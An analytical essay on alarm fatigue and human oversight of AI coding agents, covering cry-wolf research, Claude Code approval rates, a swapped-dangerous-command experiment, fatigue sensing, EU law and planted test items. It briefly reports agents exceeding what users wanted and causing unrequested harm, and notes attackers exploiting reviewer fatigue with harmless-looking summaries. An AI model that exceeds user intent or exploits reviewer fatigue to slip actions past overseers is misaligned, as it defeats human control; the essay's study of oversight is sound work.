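People respond less to alarms after repeated false ones, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is known as probability matching. The other 10 percent or so responded to all the alarms or to none.

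Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. A person who answers a random 75 percent is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25). The best policy is all or nothing, and depends on the costs. Answering is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a missed hazard) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless response)

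where p is the PPV. In the earlier example p is 1.9 percent, so the overseer should check every alarm if a missed hazard costs more than about 53 times as much as a needless check. For a deleted database that is easily true. An overseer who matched probabilities would check about one alarm in fifty, and a detector that catches 95 percent of hazards would end up stopping fewer than 2 percent of them.

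Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, examined how being able to check an alarm affects people's response to it. In four experiments, 256 people did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while also working on other tasks. The share of true alarms ranged from 10 to 90 percent. When participants could not check the alarms and half or fewer were true, most left a significant number unanswered. When they could compare the alarm with the underlying data, they ignored far fewer, even though checking took time from their other work. The benefit remained when each check took more work, but giving people an additional task affected it. This differs from Ancker's finding that workload had no effect, perhaps because Ancker measured workload in patients per year, which is a crude measure of how busy someone is when an alert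 appears.

### Complying with alarms and relying on silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) distinguishes two ways a person can trust an alarm system. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is holding back when it does not. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had hinted at these two dimensions.

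In Meyer's account, false alarms mainly reduce compliance and missed hazards mainly reduce reliance. According to Manzey and colleagues, some experiments support this separation, but in others false alarms reduced both. If the two are separate, an overseer could ignore most alarms and still depend completely on the system to flag problems. This is dangerous because the overseer would neither respond to alarms nor look for problems between them.

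Designers usually can't reduce both false alarms and missed hazards by moving the detector's threshold. The detector in the example has a sensitivity of about 3.3. With the same sensitivity and a much stricter threshold, it might flag only one safe action in 1,000 but catch 58 percent of hazards instead of 95 percent. In 100,000 actions, the overseer would get about 158 alarms instead of 5,090, and 37 percent of them would be real, but the detector would miss 42 of the 100 hazards instead of 5.

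The safer setting depends on the overseer. An overseer who checks everything stops 95 hazards with the first setting and 58 with the second. One who matches probabilities stops about 2 with the first and about 21 with the second. A designer who evaluated only the detector would choose the first setting for both.

### Fatigue or good sense

A nurse who ignores a monitor after fifty false alarms may be worn out, or may have correctly learned that the monitor is usually wrong. "Fatigue" is a misleading name for the second case, because rest would not change how the nurse responds to the alarms.

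Both accounts predict that people will respond more when the false-alarm rate falls, because there are then fewer alarms and a larger share of them are true. To separate the accounts, a researcher would have to change the number of alarms without changing the share that are true, or the reverse. If a hospital silenced half its alarms at random, a nurse worn out by the number of alarms should respond to a larger share of the rest, while a nurse who responds based on how likely an alarm is to be true should not change. If the hospital instead replaced some false alarms with true ones and kept the total the same, only the second nurse should respond more.

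The accounts also differ on how quickly people recover. If people are worn out, rest should help soon. If they have learned to distrust an alarm, they need to discover that it has improved, and those who ignore it entirely may never find out.

Before-and-after comparisons rarely establish whether removing irrelevant alerts restores attention. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists overrode 93 percent of alerts before it retired irrelevant ones and 86 percent afterwards. The drop may reflect restored attention, but the rate would have fallen just as much with no change in behavior if the hospital had removed half of its alerts and pharmacists had always overridden those.

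The camera study leaves both possibilities open, because it counted useless alarms from the same patient, and nurses learn from those to distrust that patient's monitor. Researchers at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia followed it with a larger study, using 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients. Nurses responded to critical alarms in about a minute on average, whereas the median for all alarms was 10.4 minutes, according to HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017). The lead author said in that article that nurses predicted well which alarms would matter. This supports the view that nurses were using good sense, although only 50 of the 11,745 alarms were critical. The nurses also became slower with each hour of the shift, which fatigue explains better.

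Nurses with less than a year on the job took 4.4 minutes to respond to alarms, while more experienced nurses took 8.8 minutes, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). The experienced nurses may have learned that few alarms matter, or years of alarms may have dulled their response.

Asking people whether they feel fatigued doesn't reliably show whether they are paying attention to alerts. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, some clinicians said that poor alerts didn't fatigue them because they didn't rely on those alerts. A system that treated a lack of complaints as a sign of attention would misclassify these clinicians as attentive.

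### Approving an agent's actions

The 2026 review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that some hospital staff go further and switch the alarms off. Programmers have done much the same with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default used to ask for approval before running commands or modifying files. The type of action triggered these prompts, whether or not anything looked dangerous, so very few are likely to have signalled a real hazard.

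Approval prompts also differ from alarms in the record that inattention leaves. When a nurse ignores an alarm, the record shows no response, but when a programmer clicks "approve" without considering the prompt, the record is the same as if they had considered it carefully.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described approval fatigue and reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, put the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic took this as a sign that many people were clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, since a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe.

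Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code asked them to approve, so they do object when they have a decision worth making. But a user may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because the plan is dangerous. The gap between 3 and 39 percent therefore doesn't measure lost attention either.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Overall, 62 percent had turned on a mode that skips the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Whatever the cause, an agent that asks too often can lose its overseer completely, as Fong's robot lost Picard.

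### The swapped command

Anthropic also ran an experiment that directly measured how often people approve dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

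The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind auto mode, a model that allows or blocks actions in place of most prompts. It blocked 937, or 89 percent. People blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The two also failed on many of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. People therefore caught 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5 percent of the 116 it let through. If the classifier and people in this state had both reviewed every command, and either could block it, they would have stopped 89.6 percent, barely more than the classifier alone.

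Every tester in the experiment faced a command that they should have refused, so a high approval rate can't be explained by the actions being safe, as it could be in the approval statistics. The fall from 17 to 5 percent is harder to interpret. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it did not, the people who reached fifty prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

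Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands, so we can't separate a change in sensitivity from a change in criterion. Suppose testers refused 3 percent of safe commands early on, as users do in production. If that rate later fell to about 0.5 percent, a stricter criterion would explain the whole drop. If it stayed at 3 percent, sensitivity would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2. Or more testers may have been approving commands without reading them, which would count as lapses.

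The decline also doesn't prove that anyone was tired. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a way to estimate the chance of something not yet seen, the chance that the next command is dangerous is one in seven after five safe commands and one in 52 after fifty. Someone who paid attention in proportion to that chance would catch less and less even without being tired. To separate the two explanations, a study could give some testers a break and show others dangerous commands more often, then see which group recovered.

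The setting could bias the results in either direction. Testers were paid to work on an invented project and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have cared less than real users. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, which real mistakes often aren't.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it sells Claude Code and published the study to justify making auto mode the default. Still, real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match the classifier's score. The classifier did somewhat worse in an earlier test, missing 17 percent of 52 actions from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action, and it still recommends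 that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Production data offer some support. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

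### Evidence from outside Anthropic

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison fully accepted that people stop reading confirmations. He added that the classifier would still let through 11 percent of dangerous commands, and asked for more independent verification of Anthropic's security claims, especially about malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

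Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how agents that operate websites on a person's behalf handle manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked boxes that share the user's data. They compared people working alone, an agent working alone, and an agent supervised by a person who could watch it, override it and let it resume. Supervised agents avoided more of the manipulations but still fell for some. The supervisors also had a heavier mental load and narrowed their attention to part of what was happening.

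This supports the view that an overseer is an imperfect safeguard even without a long run of prompts. But none of the study's three research questions is about how supervision changes over a session, so the study is not evidence for or against the fall from 17 to 5 percent.

Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a companion report to the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, note that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US government asked about agent security. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

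According to the same report, Anthropic's usage data shows that experienced users let more actions through automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Measuring oversight by the share of prompts a person reads would make these users look careless, though they may be following the agent's work more closely than a beginner who clicks through every request.

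## Sensing fatigue and attention from the body and from behaviour

A programmer who approves a command by reflex leaves the same record as one who has thought about it, so a machine needs other evidence to tell them apart. Some can come from sensors that measure the eyes, brain or heart, and some from the work itself, such as how long each review takes. These signals change with fatigue and attention, but also for unrelated reasons, and the same reading can mean different things in different people. Collecting them also puts the person being measured under surveillance, which European law restricts.

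### From signal to probability

A monitoring system starts with a raw signal, such as the voltage at an electrode on the scalp. It then computes features, which are numbers that summarise a few seconds of the signal. A classifier, trained on examples with labels such as "alert" or "drowsy", converts the features into a score for each label. Some systems add a state estimator, which combines successive scores because people rarely go from alert to exhausted and back within seconds. The system must still estimate how likely a person in that state is to answer correctly.

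*DeltaGateNet* (Yip, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier of this kind for drivers. It learns its own features from electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. For each electrode, the program computes the change from one reading to the next and puts rises and falls in separate channels. Learned filters pick out patterns in these changes, and the program averages the results over the segment. A final stage produces a number for each class, and the numbers add up to one.

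A program's drowsiness scores are not necessarily reliable probabilities. If it gives "drowsy" a score of 0.9 in a hundred segments of data, the driver should be drowsy in about ninety of them. Someone has to check this on people who were not in the training data.

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the times it reports fatigue, for the same reason that most alarms are false. Suppose an overseer is tired 10 percent of the time, and a classifier recognises both tired and alert people correctly 83 percent of the time. This is roughly how well Yip and colleagues' program distinguished alert from drowsy drivers it had never seen. When the classifier reports fatigue, the probability that the overseer really is tired is

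0.1 × 0.83 / (0.1 × 0.83 + 0.9 × 0.17) ≈ 35%

With 97 percent accuracy, which is about what the program achieved on familiar drivers, the probability would be 78 percent.

In the earlier example, an alert person was right 90 percent of the time and a tired one 60 percent. This overseer's expected accuracy is therefore 87 percent before the classifier reports anything. A report of fatigue lowers it to 79 percent if the classifier is 83 percent accurate, and to 67 percent if it is 97 percent accurate. The lost robot did better when it didn't ask people who were right less than 80 percent of the time, so after a report of fatigue from the weaker classifier, asking and not asking would work about equally well.

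A classifier that misreads someone's brain activity or eyelids will probably misread them again a few seconds later, which limits how much repeated readings help. Three reports of fatigue in a row would raise the probability of fatigue from 10 to 93 percent only if the 83 percent classifier's errors were independent.

### What each signal measures

PERCLOS (percentage of eyelid closure) is usually defined as the share of time the eyelids cover at least 80 percent of the pupil. Researchers measure it over a minute or more to capture slow drooping rather than ordinary blinks. At a PERCLOS of 0.15, a person's eyes are nearly shut for nine seconds in every minute. A camera can measure PERCLOS without contact, but it is a late sign of sleepiness and doesn't detect mind-wandering when the eyes are open.

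An eye tracker measures where the eyes point and for how long. It can show that a reviewer never looked at the line containing a dangerous command, and so can't have judged it. If the reviewer did look at the line, the tracker can't confirm that they were thinking about it, because people's eyes can move along text while their thoughts are elsewhere. Trackers also record pupil width, which increases with mental effort but responds more strongly to light.

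EEG researchers often divide the signal into frequency bands and measure the power in each. Theta waves have about 4 to 8 cycles per second, alpha waves 8 to 13 and beta waves 13 to 30. Theta and alpha tend to grow as people become drowsy, while beta is associated with active concentration. The engagement index combines them:

engagement = beta / (alpha + theta)

If beta power is 6 and alpha and theta are both 5, the index is 6/(5 + 5) = 0.6. If alpha then rises to 8 and theta to 7, it falls to 6/(8 + 7) = 0.4. Taking a ratio cancels differences in overall signal strength between people. But theta at the front of the head also increases when people hold more in memory, so a difficult decision can lower the index just as drowsiness does. Tension in the jaw or forehead adds power in the beta range and can make a person appear more engaged than they are.

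Heart-rate variability is the variation in the time between heartbeats. One common measure is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. For intervals of 800, 840, 790 and 830 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −50 and 40, and the result is about 44 milliseconds. Variability tends to fall under stress and mental effort, but breathing, posture, exercise, age and medicines also affect it. A stable estimate normally requires a minute or more of heartbeats, so the measure is too slow to capture a person's state during a three-second approval.

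Near-infrared imaging shines light through the skull and measures how much comes back. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the technique can estimate activity in the outer part of the brain. Muscle tension disturbs the signal less than it disturbs EEG, but the signal lags brain activity by several seconds because blood flow is slow to respond.

Because each signal has its own weaknesses, researchers often combine them. In *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025), participants in a simulated robot-supervision task wore a chest strap, motion trackers, an eye tracker and two armbands, while a microphone and a noise meter recorded sound. This much equipment may be impractical for someone who approves commands at a desk.

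### Familiar people and new people

A classifier can look much better than it is if it is tested on people who were also in its training data. Yip and colleagues tested theirs with and without this overlap, using recordings from driving simulators. In one dataset, 23 people drove for about two hours, and the classifier sorted eight-second segments into alert, semi-fatigued and fatigued. In the other, 11 people had to steer back whenever the car drifted out of its lane. The classifier used the three seconds of EEG before each drift to predict whether the driver would react slowly.

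*Practical flow state detection* (2026) used EEG headbands to detect flow, the state of being absorbed in an activity, by comparing people playing a game with people relaxing. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) used wearable devices to estimate stress and effort in 21 people, each time training on 20 of them and testing on the one left out. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy for each class, so guessing between two classes scores 50 percent.

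| What the classifier estimated | Familiar people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Three levels of fatigue (Yip and colleagues) | 81.9% | 55.6% |
| Alert or drowsy, equal numbers of each (Yip and colleagues) | 96.8% | 83.2% |
| Alert or drowsy, natural mix (Yip and colleagues) | 96.8% | 84.5% |
| Playing or relaxing (*Practical flow state detection*) | 97% | 76–83% |
| Stress (*Synheart Capacity*) | – | 70% |
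| Effort (*Synheart Capacity*) | – | 72% |

The full program identified three levels of fatigue in new people with 55.6 percent accuracy, only 12 points better than a stripped-down version that had learned almost nothing. The stripped-down version got 43.7 percent right, about what it would get by always choosing the most common class. The figures for drowsiness are better but uncertain, because with 11 drivers each test group contained only about two people.

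Average accuracy also hides large differences between people. In *Synheart Capacity*, balanced accuracy for stress ranged from 51 percent for one person, barely better than chance, to 98 percent for another. A machine that assumed 70 percent for everyone would rely on its readings too much for some people and too little for others.

Calibrating the system for each person would help, but someone has to record the person both alert and tired and label the recordings correctly. The calibration also may not last. The 81.9 percent in the table comes from training and testing on different parts of the same two-hour drive, so it doesn't show how well the program would work a week later. The person may also start a task that the recordings don't cover, a problem that *A Survey of Machine Learning for Estimating Workload* (2024) discusses.

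### What the labels measure

A perfect score in these tests would mean only that the classifier had reproduced its training labels, and those labels measure different things in different studies.

The two-hour driving dataset labels fatigue by PERCLOS, a measure of eyelid closure. Drivers count as alert up to 0.35 and as fatigued above 0.7. Under the usual definition of PERCLOS, a driver whose eyes were nearly shut for 20 seconds of every minute would still count as alert, though Yip and colleagues define it more loosely and give no threshold for closure. These labels also limit what the EEG can add, because a camera can measure eyelid closure directly.

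In the lane-keeping dataset, the labels come from reaction time. These labels are closer to what an autonomous system needs, because they measure how well the driver performs, and the EEG was recorded before the event. But how quickly a person steers doesn't determine how well they judge whether a command is dangerous.

*Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* based its workload labels on task load. The researchers varied how many tasks people had to handle, and a modelling tool assigned each moment a workload value, which the paper calls "pseudo ground truth". Two people with the same tasks therefore get the same label, even if one is coping easily and the other is overwhelmed.

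The labels in the flow study depend on what people were doing. The classifier was most accurate in the first minute of the game and somewhat less accurate later. If flow takes time to develop, a classifier that detects flow should become more accurate as the game goes on. The headband may instead have been detecting that people were playing, perhaps partly from movements of the eyes and face.

Researchers can also ask people how tired or stressed they feel. No sensor measures these feelings directly, but asking interrupts the work, and people may not notice their own decline or may not want to admit it.

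These measures can conflict. A skilled overseer may have a high task load and feel stressed during a busy hour, yet still catch every dangerous action. In a quiet hour, the same person may have a low task load and wide-open eyes, feel fine and miss the only dangerous action. A classifier trained on task load would rate the overseer as more fit to answer in the quiet hour. A machine that requests approval needs the probability that the person will recognise a danger, and none of the classifiers in these four studies was trained to predict that.

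### Signs in the work itself

Signs of fatigue or inattention in a person's work can be detected without extra equipment and are closer to the decision that matters. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes several for people who oversee AI agents. A reviewer may be losing attention if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if they don't get longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. Other signs are disagreeing with the agent less often and no longer asking for more information when the stakes rise.

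A very short review is stronger evidence of inattention than a long review is of attention. Someone who approves a 400-line change in three seconds can't have read it, whether or not they are tired, but someone who takes ten minutes may have spent nine of them doing something else. Comparing review time with the complexity of the change helps to distinguish skilled reviewers from careless ones, because a reviewer who has become faster through practice should still spend longer on a long change than on a short one.

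Disagreement is harder to interpret because it also falls when the agent improves. Fatigue can also either raise or lower the acceptance rate. In Ancker's study, which Mitchell and colleagues cite as an example of acceptance rates shifting with fatigue, overloaded clinicians accepted a smaller share of reminders. A tired programmer, however, is likely to accept more prompts. Both move towards the response that takes the least effort, which is dismissing a reminder for the clinician and approving a command for the programmer. A system therefore has to identify the easiest response before it can treat a change in the acceptance rate as a warning.

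A reviewer who asks for less evidence may have stopped paying attention or know the code well. It is safer to compare reviewers with their own earlier behaviour on similar cases than with one another.

Mitchell and colleagues argue for using these signs but don't test them, so they give no accuracy figures to compare with those for EEG. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work, which tests the reviewer's judgement more directly.

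### The case for monitoring and its risks

Defenders of monitoring argue that fatigue is hard to notice in any other way. Yip and colleagues describe it as a hidden state that builds up gradually, so it is hard to detect from drivers' own reports or from an investigation after a crash. Continuous measurement could let a vehicle intervene before the driver loses control. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that having someone oversee an AI agent doesn't guarantee that the oversight works, so organisations should measure whether it does. An organisation that measured nothing would not notice a decline like the one in Anthropic's experiment with swapped commands. Monitoring could also protect overseers from blame for mistakes they made at the end of an overly long shift.

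This case is strongest where a mistake could kill someone. But a sensor should also work better than scheduled breaks. Giving everyone a break each half-hour requires no personal data, and it targets the period in which many people's performance declines most in laboratory monitoring tasks. To justify its intrusion, a sensor would have to identify people whom that schedule misses, and the accuracy figures above don't measure this.

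Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring how people review is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to evaluate performance. An employer with a minute-by-minute record of fatigue could use it to decide whom to discipline or dismiss. Workers who expect this have a reason to hide their tiredness and avoid asking for breaks. The machine would then lose one of its best sources of information, workers' own reports that they need to stop.

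Behavioural measures can also fall prey to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less informative once it is a target. Reviewers who know that the system times them can wait twenty seconds before clicking. If their employer tracks disagreement, they can reject a few harmless actions, which improves their record but slows the work and catches no harmful ones. Either tactic raises the system's estimate of their reliability without making them more reliable. Eyelid movements and brain activity are harder to fake, but measuring them is more intrusive.

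Sensing will be less accurate for some people than for others. A camera may misread people with narrow eyes, drooping eyelids or glasses. Thick hair can get in the way of electrodes, dark hair and skin absorb more near-infrared light, and age and heart medicines change heart-rate variability. If the system uses one threshold for everybody, it could repeatedly report some people as fatigued while they are fully alert, and they could lose work or responsibility as a result. Comparing each person with their own baseline reduces this bias but requires the employer to collect more data about them.

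### Fatigue and emotion in European law

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Under Recital 18, emotions do not include physical states such as pain or fatigue. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a system that detects tiredness in pilots or drivers, alerts them and suggests breaks. The Commission does not regard this as emotion recognition, so the ban does not cover it.

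According to the Commission, employers may not use AI devices to measure employees' boredom, or to measure anxiety from stress levels, unless stress or poor concentration would create a specific danger, for example around dangerous machines or chemicals. Even then, they may not use the data for other purposes, such as assessing performance. They also may not monitor stress generally or use systems that detect burnout or depression.

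This line is hard to apply when monitoring overseers, because researchers disagree about whether people on watch miss things out of fatigue or boredom. A system could fall under the ban if it attributed a lapse to boredom, but would not if it attributed the same lapse to fatigue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* also notes that pain and fatigue produce expressions that resemble emotions, and that telling them apart would require examining each case in detail.

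The safety exception is also narrow. The Commission limits it to protecting life and health, not property. An employer therefore could not rely on it to measure boredom in programmers whose worst likely mistake is letting an agent delete a database. Any use must be strictly necessary, and the assessment should consider whether less intrusive methods would work. The Commission adds that continuous monitoring through wearables may increase stress at work.

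The ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The Commission interprets that term broadly to include heartbeats, EEG, eye tracking and the rhythm of a person's typing, but not what they write. A system may track where students look during an online exam if it doesn't infer emotions, but it may not use emotion recognition to infer their interest and attention. Review times and approval rates probably fall outside the ban, since they record decisions about the work, but the guidelines do not discuss them. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted.

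A system that escapes the ban may still count as high-risk, which brings further obligations. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's account of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines on classification, this category includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance and systems that allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or characteristics. A machine that sends requests to whichever employee it currently rates most reliable appears to fit the second description. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), reports that the draft excludes health and safety monitoring from the category, so the same fatigue sensor could be high-risk in one use and not in another. The main requirements for high-risk employment systems apply from 2 December 2027 under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

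Data-protection law applies whether or not the AI Act does. The purpose limitation principle in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the reuse of data that an employer collected for another reason. The GDPR also defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act does, as only data that can identify a particular person. The Commission would apply each definition under its own law. The Future of Privacy Forum objects that, under recital 14 of the AI Act, the Act's definition should be read in the light of the GDPR's. If the narrower definition applied to the ban, many systems that infer emotions without identifying anyone would not be covered.

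An employer can breach the GDPR even when the data it analyses are not biometric in the regulation's sense. In the Budapest Bank case of 2022, the Hungarian data-protection authority examined a bank that used AI to analyse emotions in the voices of customers and employees. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data, found several breaches of the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. It also held that the bank had to weigh its employees' interests separately from its customers', because employees are subordinate and therefore vulnerable.

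## Estimating a helper's reliability from their answers

A person's past answers are more direct evidence of whether they will answer correctly than their eyelid movements or heart rate, but the machine can use them only if it can find out which were right. A lost robot can check an occupant's directions at the next landmark, but when an overseer refuses an agent's command, the command never runs, so the agent can't check whether the refusal was right. Designers get around this by mixing in cases whose answers they already know, or by comparing the answers of several people.

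### Counting against known answers

The simplest method counts right and wrong answers, starting from a prior, which is the machine's estimate before it has any answers from this person. A convenient prior is the beta distribution. Beta(a, b) treats an unknown probability as if the machine had already recorded a right answers and b wrong ones, and its mean is a/(a + b). After r more right answers and w more wrong ones, it becomes

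Beta(a + r, b + w)

Suppose the prior for an overseer's chance of catching a dangerous action is Beta(8, 2), with a mean of 0.80. The machine then plants 20 dangerous actions, and the overseer catches 12. The updated distribution is Beta(20, 10), with a mean of 0.67. The raw score is 0.60, but the prior counts as ten earlier observations and pulls the estimate up. Even after 20 tests, the overseer's true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.8.

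If one request in 50 is a planted item, those 20 tests take 1,000 requests. At one request a minute, that is almost 17 hours of work, but a person can tire within an hour. In that hour the overseer would see about one planted item, and missing it would lower the estimate only from 0.80 to 0.73. Planting one item in every five requests would make testing ten times as fast, but the overseer would then spend a fifth of the working day on planted items.

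Planted dangerous actions also measure only the hit rate, the share of dangerous actions that the overseer refuses. An overseer who refused every request would score 100 percent, so the machine needs planted safe actions too, or another way to estimate how often the overseer refuses safe ones.

### Planted threats in baggage screening

Airports have used planted items in real work for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4 percent of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the software immediately reveals whether it was planted. If so, the screener has to examine the bag again without the added picture. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports also reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

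Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,199,838 planted images from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. To test whether the scores separated good screeners from weak ones, they split each person's images at random into two halves and correlated the two hit rates across screeners. If the scores were pure luck, the correlation would be zero. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how a correlation r grows when a test becomes k times as long:

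new correlation = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The formula fitted the airport's data well. Reaching 0.7, the usual minimum for comparing groups, took an average of 125 planted images. Reaching 0.8, the recommended minimum for decisions about an individual, took 214, and reaching 0.9 took 481. A screener saw about 345 planted images in six months, so collecting enough for a decision about retraining took nearly four months.

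The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189, because average scores rose and screeners' results became more alike. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the stored threats. Buser and colleagues could not separate these explanations. They advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

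These correlations measure how well a score ranks people, but a machine deciding whether to rely on one overseer needs the margin of error on that person's own rate. If every screener were equally good, the correlation would be zero no matter how precisely the airport measured each one.

Screeners' scores on planted images predicted how well they would detect real objects. In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags, and screeners caught 79 percent of them. For each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on planted images, the odds of passing a covert test were almost 50 percent higher. But screeners caught a larger share of planted threats than real ones, so a score of 90 percent does not mean a screener will find 90 percent of real bombs.

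Unrealistic images could explain part of that gap. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 planted images and judged 34 percent unrealistic, including guns lying where no terrorist would leave them and threats that appeared to pass through solid objects. They judged 8 percent of images unrealistic when the threat was in a bag and 65 percent when it was among loose items in a tray.

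The effect of visible flaws on scores seems to be small, though. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers tested 83 other screeners and found that threats at an odd angle to the items around them were easier to spot. They estimated that without these threats, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8 percent. That estimate does not cover the guns in implausible places.

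Planted items can also change the performance they are supposed to measure, because they make people less likely to miss rare targets. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students search for a T among misshapen Ls. One in ten of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered through the session or in a block in the middle, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays.

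In a second experiment, students searched for both Ts and Os, and their improvement on each letter depended on how often it had appeared among the planted displays. Overseers who regularly see planted file deletions may therefore get better at catching file deletions but not at noticing stolen passwords. Their scores would overestimate how well they catch dangers unlike the planted ones, and how well they would work if the planting stopped.

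### Gold questions and canaries

Companies that pay people online to label data check the workers' reliability with gold questions, which are planted items with known answers. Gold questions can be expensive. In *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021), workers judged references from a public database six at a time, and two of each six were gold questions, so a third of the paid work was checking. The researchers also had to prepare the known answers by hand.

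*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions, whose answers are already known, should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. A worker would get 10 gold questions for 100 labels and 100 for 10,000, so the share of work spent on checking falls from 10 to 1 percent. The rule makes sense if the worker's quality is steady, but if the worker tires, most of the 100 checks would no longer reflect their current quality. The paper also warns that gold questions drawn from a small pool repeat, and workers notice and flag them.

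The choice of questions matters as much as the number. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied people who choose the better of two answers from a language model. In one of their models, a worker either judges a question carefully or picks at random. When the right answer is clear, a careful worker always chooses it and a random one does so half the time. A score of 80 percent on such questions therefore implies careful work on 60 percent of them (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8). But if careful people split 60 to 40 on a question, a careful worker agrees with the majority 60 percent of the time and a random one 50 percent, so the answer is almost no evidence of whether the worker was careful.

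Liu and colleagues conclude that gold questions must have answers that are known with certainty and must look like ordinary questions. In their experiments, such questions revealed workers' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which tell the reader to give a particular response. They also analysed workers who know that a bonus depends on the test and adjust their effort accordingly. In that case, the scheme's error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Quadrupling the number of questions cuts the error by little more than half, whereas in ordinary statistical testing the chance of a mistake can fall exponentially.

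Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking people who review AI agents with planted errors, which they call canaries. If a reviewer missed one, the employer could give them a break, a different task or retraining. They have not tested the idea. Anthropic's vendor in effect used a canary when it swapped a dangerous command into each tester's session, but one canary per tester could measure only the group's reliability, not each tester's.

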